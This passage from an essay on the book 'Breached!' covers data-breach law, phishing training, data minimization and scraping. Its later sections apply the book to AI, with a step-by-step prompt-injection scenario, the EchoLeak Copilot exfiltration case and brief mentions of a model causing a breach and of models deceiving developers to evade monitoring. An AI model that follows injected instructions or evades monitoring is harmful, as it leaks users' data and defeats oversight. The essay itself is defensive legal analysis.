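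Wyrick Robbins' *Don't Call It a Breach Rule*, a law firm blog post, calls this reading surprisingly broad because it covers disclosures a company makes intentionally. Tatum (2026), in *Ring the Alarm*, finds the wider definition helpful but the FTC's enforcement inconsistent. The wider definition would also lead to more breach letters, when the book complains that people already get too many.

### Bambauer's case for keeping them apart

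Derek Bambauer, in *Privacy Versus Security* (2013), argues that the law should treat privacy and security separately. Privacy disputes involve competing claims that each have some merit. An insurer and a patient, for example, may both have reasons for wanting control of a medical file. A security flaw, however, helps only the attacker, so Bambauer argues that regulators should punish security failures more readily and more heavily than privacy violations.

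Solove and Hartzog reply that security involves choices about values too, because every safeguard reduces convenience. They also describe the effects of separating privacy from security inside companies. The law professor Ari Waldman interviewed technologists and found that few engineers remembered meeting privacy staff one-on-one. Some companies gave the IT department a budget to fix security flaws and then told customers that they were protecting privacy.

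Both sides can be right because they are mostly discussing different things. A company can have one team look after its data while the law sets separate penalties for a poorly secured server and a debatable use of information. Bambauer's distinction also fits Cambridge Analytica better than Facebook's did. Facebook had decided that developers must not pass the data on, but did little to enforce that rule. In Bambauer's terms, failing to enforce a decision about access looks like a security failure, even though nobody broke in.

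### Passwords and second factors

Chapter 8 is about security rules that are too hard for people to follow. Employers used to require passwords with capitals, digits and symbols, and made staff change them every few months. Staff coped by writing the password on a note beside the monitor or using the same one everywhere. Reuse is usually the worse habit, since a remote hacker can't see the note. In 2013 Chris Correa, an executive of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, tried a former colleague's old password on the scouting database of the Houston Astros, where the colleague then worked. The password worked, and Correa later went to prison.

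Official guidance now agrees with the book about passwords, and partly did before the book came out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes password guidelines that federal agencies follow but private companies are free to ignore. According to Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-63B Rev. 4*, the 2017 edition already advised against rules on symbols and capitals and did not require regular changes. The 2025 edition forbids such rules and calls for a new password only when someone may have stolen the old one. It instead requires at least 15 characters where the password is the only protection.

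Hartzog recommends two-factor authentication, which combines a password with something else, such as a code sent by text message or a fingerprint. This would stop someone like Correa, who had only the password. But a fake login page can also ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and hardware security keys avoid this by responding only to the genuine site, so the user doesn't have to spot the fake. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services at the middle of three security levels to offer an option that resists phishing, and federal agencies must make their staff use one. NIST also won't accept a fingerprint or face scan as a factor by itself, which fits the book's caution about fingerprints.

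### Does phishing training work?

The book also calls for more education, but the best evidence on the usual workplace training is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a lesson, in a different format for each group. Those in the control group saw only an error page.

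The trained groups clicked less often, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. In a company with 1,000 employees, that is about 17 fewer clicks on each email, and an attacker may need only one click. The choice of bait mattered much more. Under 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

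Lack of attention explains part of this. Employees completed only 24 percent of the lessons, and more than half ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking than those who started one and gave up, though people who finish lessons may simply be more careful. The study also found no benefit from having recently taken the hospital's annual security course. That result is weaker because all employees had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

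Most other trials had similar results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months, and Ho and colleagues report that those who received training did worse than those who did not. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training helps by reminding people of the threat, since few of them read the material. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a more hopeful result from an experiment with 355 people at a university, in which those trained in mindfulness were less likely to fall for a fake email ten days later than those given rule-based training or none.

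So the evidence doesn't support providing more of the training that most organizations buy. Better kinds of training may still help, but the evidence strongly supports the book's broader view that security should not depend on everyone noticing every trick. Solove has a commercial interest in training, as his company TeachPrivacy sells privacy and security courses.

### Objections to keeping less data

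Unlike most of the book's other proposals, data minimization works even if nobody ever discovers the breach. It also avoids the problem Stein identified, since deleting old files doesn't increase a company's chance of a fine.

One objection to minimization is that tax, employment and medical rules often require organizations to keep records for years. NIST also tells services in its guidelines to follow any retention schedules that apply to them. Minimization laws usually make an exception for legal duties, which removes the conflict between the laws. But attackers can still steal the records, so organizations have to isolate the ones they can't delete.

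The loss to research is harder to avoid. Hartzog says that the only perfectly secure database is one that has gone through a wood chipper, but that destroys the data's benefits too. Old patient records may reveal side effects of a drug that are slow to appear, a use nobody could have specified when the hospital collected the records. Lawmakers can exempt research, but they have to define it narrowly, or companies will call ordinary market analysis research and keep all their data.

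It is also hard to define what data is "necessary". Most state privacy laws limit companies to the data they need for the purposes they disclose, so a company can collect more by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's stricter 2024 law allows only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer has requested, and sensitive data must be strictly necessary. This closes the loophole, but companies can still argue about what the product is. The owner of a free app might say that targeted advertising is necessary because it pays for the service. Maryland's attorney general has said that the answer depends on what a reasonable consumer would expect. Courts often apply tests like this, but such a test gives little help to a company deciding what data to delete.

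### Minimization at the FTC and in Vermont

The FTC has made some companies delete data under its general powers. After a breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, exposed the data of about 2.5 million people, the agency ordered the company to destroy what it didn't need and limit what it collected in future. In 2024 it accused Blackbaud, which supplies software to charities, of keeping former customers' data for years longer than necessary. It treated the retention itself as an unfair practice and required a deletion schedule. The agency issued both orders after a breach, a habit the book criticizes. Hartzog has proposed that it instead make a rule requiring all companies to minimize the data they collect and keep. He thinks this has better prospects than a national privacy law, because both parties in Congress dislike hacking.

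States have moved faster, but the details are contested. In 2024 Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill that contained a test like Maryland's and a limited right to sue. On February 4, 2026, Hartzog spoke at a joint hearing of two Vermont legislative committees and submitted chapter 7 to them. He told them that if he could keep only one privacy rule, it would be "substantive" minimization, the kind Maryland has.

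In spring 2026, a House draft of a new Vermont bill, S.71, included substantive data minimization requirements. *Testimony of Gaurav Laroia* (2026), by a former FTC adviser, supported them. The *Vermont Organization Letter on Data Privacy* (2026), from eleven business and medical groups, objected that the witnesses included no Vermont employers or health care providers, who would bear the costs. The Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Data Privacy* (2026) reports that more than 100 businesses signed a letter asking Vermont to stay consistent with neighboring states.

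The businesses largely won on this point. The governor signed S.71 on June 16, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that the final law ties data collection to the purposes a company discloses and only the attorney general can enforce it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) that it had urged legislators to vote against the bill.

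Chapter 7 could not have settled the argument, because it calls for data to be "adequate, relevant, and necessary" without specifying who decides the purpose. In the WhoWhatWhy interview, Hartzog described minimization as collecting no more than a company needs for "a stated purpose", which is close to what Vermont enacted. Vermont's act may do more for data mapping, because it gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. Solove and Hartzog observe that a similar right in California forces businesses to find out what data they have.

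## Applying the book's argument to AI systems and their data

*Breached!* is about personal data and largely leaves out infrastructure, trade secrets and cyberwarfare, so it bears directly on only some of the security problems that AI raises. Its argument covers developers who train models on real people's words and pictures, chatbot companies that store what users tell them, and businesses that let AI assistants open their email and customer files. It applies only by analogy to the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) or to a model that does something dangerous by itself.

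### Scraping and training data

*The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) discusses scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of data from websites. Search engines have long depended on scraping, and AI companies now do it on a much larger scale to train their models. The startup Clearview AI copied more than three billion images to build a facial recognition tool, which it supplies mostly to the police.

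The article examines eight principles behind most privacy laws and concludes that scraping violates all of them. Scrapers don't ask people for consent to collect their data, and people can't demand deletion from a company they have never heard of. Scraping is also the opposite of data minimization, because scrapers take whatever they can reach and may decide later what to do with it. It is incompatible with data security too, because a website's promise to share users' data only with partners it has checked means little if any bot can copy the same pages.

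Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping is sometimes a data breach, even when the pages are public. They want websites to take reasonable precautions, such as blocking suspicious bots and limiting how much one visitor can download. Privacy regulators from Britain, Australia and several other countries have also said that mass scraping can be a reportable breach. Solove and Hartzog observe that the regulators' joint statement concentrated on the websites rather than the scrapers. *Breached!* criticizes data security law for a similar focus on the organizations that are breached. Imposing a security duty only on websites would repeat that mistake, but Solove and Hartzog would restrict scrapers as well.

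Closing one route to the data can also make another more attractive. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, many social networks restricted the official channels through which outside developers could request data, or charged more for them, which gave companies more reason to scrape the data instead.

Scrapers usually answer that public data is free to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is just automated browsing and records only what a human visitor could. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public profiles probably didn't violate the federal anti-hacking statute, because the profiles weren't behind a password. But that statute covers breaking into computers, so the ruling doesn't settle what privacy law should allow.

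Solove and Hartzog reply that scale changes the risk. They cite a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in the FBI's compilations of criminal histories, although reporters could have found many of the same facts by searching courthouses one at a time. This reply is strong against Clearview, whose product is meant to identify individuals. It is weaker against developers of language models, who mostly want to capture how people write, although their models sometimes reproduce personal details from the training data.

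Developers also argue that useful models need enormous training sets, and Solove and Hartzog accept much of this. They oppose a total ban on scraping, which would hurt search engines, journalists and researchers and would favor big platforms that can train on their own users' data. They would allow mass scraping of personal data only in the public interest. The benefits to society would have to outweigh the risks and at least match the scraper's own gains. Convenience alone, such as a more efficient workplace, would not count.

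It is hard to say whether a general-purpose chatbot would pass this test, partly because its developer can't list every use in advance. Saving office workers time doesn't count, but helping a patient understand a diagnosis might. A narrower rule requiring developers to filter personal details out of training data might be easier to apply. A model may need trillions of words, but not the phone numbers and home addresses among them, and developers can filter out many of these before training. Filters miss some, and removing every name would leave a model unable to answer questions about public figures. Still, a regulator could check whether a company had filtered its data more easily than whether its product was good for society.

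Solove argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) that AI mostly worsens old privacy problems, and that privacy law could address many of them if lawmakers fixed its longstanding faults. The problems arise from both the inputs and the outputs of AI systems. Data minimization helps more with inputs than with outputs, such as when a system infers a pregnancy or an illness from shopping records a company had good reason to keep. In *2025 Highlights*, a summary of his work that year, Solove describes an article he wrote with Hideyuki Matsumi, which argues that the law should treat algorithmic predictions differently from other inferences.

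### Chat logs and the Mixpanel breach

The book's argument applies more easily to chat logs than to scraped data, because a company collects chat logs from its own users and can choose how long to keep them. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, so a leak could be very harmful. Deleting old chats would limit the harm, but a company isn't always free to do so. In 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

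In November 2025, a breach affected OpenAI's customers through Mixpanel, an analytics vendor that measured how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack on analytics firm Mixpanel* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Mixpanel detected a phishing attack by text message on November 8. The attacker exported customer data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but it did not include chats, passwords or payment details.

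OpenAI stressed that nobody had breached its own systems, a defense similar to Snapchat's, but it also notified the affected customers, dropped Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its vendors. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had submitted help requests.

The breach was fairly mild because Mixpanel held only limited data. It could probably have held less, since a company can usually count website visits with random identifiers instead of names and email addresses. Collecting less would have protected people better than OpenAI's advice to watch for phishing, given how little such reminders achieved at UC San Diego Health. Earlier notice would also have helped. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but didn't share the affected data until November 25, and OpenAI published its notice the next day.

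### How prompt injection works

AI assistants create a more unusual risk when they can read both private files and messages from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's guide to the problem, distinguish typing the instructions straight into the tool from planting them in something it reads later. The second method is more dangerous because the attacker never needs access to the tool. A typical attack would go like this:

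1. A company gives an assistant access to its email and files.
2. An attacker emails an employee a message containing instructions, perhaps in white text on a white background.
3. The employee asks the assistant an ordinary question, and it reads the attacker's message while looking for the answer.
4. The model processes the company's instructions, the employee's question and the attacker's text as one stream, with no reliable barrier between orders and material to analyze.
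5. If the model follows the attacker's text, it may find confidential files and send them out.

Researchers at the security company Aim showed in 2025 that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send out data from a company's files and internal chats without an employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, and said it had affected no customers.

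Defenses do stop some attempts. Two Brazilian lawyers hid text in a court petition telling an AI system to contest it only superficially. The court's software detected the text, and the judge fined them about $16,500. But no current technique reliably stops a determined attacker, so Bush and Gray advise companies to limit what an assistant can do if an attack succeeds. Their test is what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta" of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The worst leaks need all three, so removing any one prevents them, even if the model still follows the hidden instructions.

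They also recommend that a person review important decisions. Chapter 8 of *Breached!* gives some reason for caution, because an employee who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one out of habit.

### Who could have prevented the Drift thefts?

A case from August 2025 shows how responsibility divides when an AI assistant exposes real people's data. Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many of those companies had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce, a large supplier of business software. Bush and Gray recount that a hacker reached data at more than 700 organizations without having to trick the model. The hacker stole and used Drift's access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password.

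Salesloft, the designer, could have done the most. It held keys to hundreds of companies' records in one place, which made it what the book calls an amplifier. It later said the intruder had entered its code repository months earlier, so it had time to notice.

The companies that deployed Drift could have limited what it could read and where it could connect from. Okta, which sells login software, reported that the hacker tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses. Salesforce, which stored the records, could have made such limits the default, so that customers didn't each have to think of them.

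The people in the records could do little. Some could have avoided pasting passwords into support requests, but they had no way of knowing that a chat agent would have access to those requests. Yet they receive the breach letters, while breach notification laws put most of the duties on the companies that deployed Drift.

### A flaw that nobody can remove

Drift's tokens needed ordinary protection, so holding Salesloft responsible for them would be fairly simple. Holding a designer responsible for prompt injection is harder, because one who has tried every known defense can say that no competitor could have done better, and negligence law generally doesn't require the impossible.

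But the designer still decides what the assistant can do. An assistant that reads strangers' email doesn't need to be able to send files to any internet address without asking. Allowing this by default looks like a poor design choice, even if the model's vulnerability to manipulation is unavoidable. Under Dempsey's proposal for software liability, courts could treat an unnecessary lethal trifecta as a notorious defect and give the safe harbor to designers who had limited the assistant's powers but still fell victim to a new attack.

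People buy AI assistants for the same powers that make them dangerous. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers, consult private files and send replies. If a customer turns on those powers after a clear warning, some of the responsibility should move to the customer.

Strict liability would make designers pay even when they had been careful. They profit from the risk, and paying for the damage would give them a reason to hold back the most dangerous features until defenses improve. But strict liability could leave the market to companies rich enough to insure themselves. It would also bring back the problem Stein identified, because designers who keep good records of what their assistants do would discover more leaks and so pay for more of them. Liability for unsafe defaults avoids much of this, since a regulator can inspect a default before anyone exploits it.

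### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers used an internal AI tool to help steal about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The hackers stole money rather than personal data, so this wasn't a data breach in the book's sense, but they got in through the kind of human weakness the book describes.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarizes Binance's report. In June an engineer clicked a malicious search ad and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for programmers. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test, which installed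 malware on his work computer. On October 20 the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, which they used to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One machine held a token for deploying software. On October 29 the attackers used the token to run a malicious script and began draining the wallets. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3.

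Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, stresses that the first engineer had wanted to install an AI coding tool. The headline overstates the importance of this, since a malicious ad for any other program could have had the same effect. The ad network that carried this ad is the kind of distributor Solove and Hartzog want to hold accountable.

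Ori Segal, who runs a security company, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He argues that what was new was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The attackers otherwise relied on a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he says "none of it required a model". He seems right about the methods, but the AI tool still mattered because it helped the compromise spread from one computer to three. Muncaster's summary doesn't mention hidden instructions, so the theft may have been more like Drift than like prompt injection.

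Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. This promise would address Stein's problem inside a company, where fear of punishment can also discourage people from revealing a breach.

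### Stolen weights, unsafe models and the new AI laws

The book's remedies apply less well to the theft of model weights. A developer can keep fewer copies of a model and give fewer people access to them, but it can't delete the weights and still have a product. There may also be no identifiable victims to notify. The book's emphasis on acting early is the most useful part of the analogy, because nobody can recall a stolen model or change it like a password.

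When an AI model behaves unsafely, there may be no human attacker. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The book's approach is still useful for asking which companies could have contained the model. But the threat of prison does not deter a model, and credit freezes and better user passwords do little to stop it from attacking computers.

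Several American states now regulate such dangers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *Breached!* came out before all of them, so comparing them with its argument is an inference.

The reporting rules look most like breach notification. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If the book is right about breaches, such reports will do little by themselves to prevent the first disaster. But they go to officials who can compare incidents across companies and warn other developers, whereas people who receive breach letters can do little with them. California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer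 to evade monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, so some reports should arrive before any harm.

A developer that doesn't look for incidents will have fewer to report, much like the online services Stein describes. Rules that apply before an incident could help. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks. Illinois goes further. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company's monitoring would notice an incident.

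This is closer to the earlier intervention that Solove and Hartzog want, but it has familiar weaknesses. A company that writes its own framework can promise less, and auditors can mistake good paperwork for good security, as Target's did. The reporting rules concern catastrophic dangers from the largest developers' models, so they usually wouldn't cover a theft like the one involving Drift or an ordinary leak of chat logs. Victims would then be left with the breach notification laws the book criticizes.
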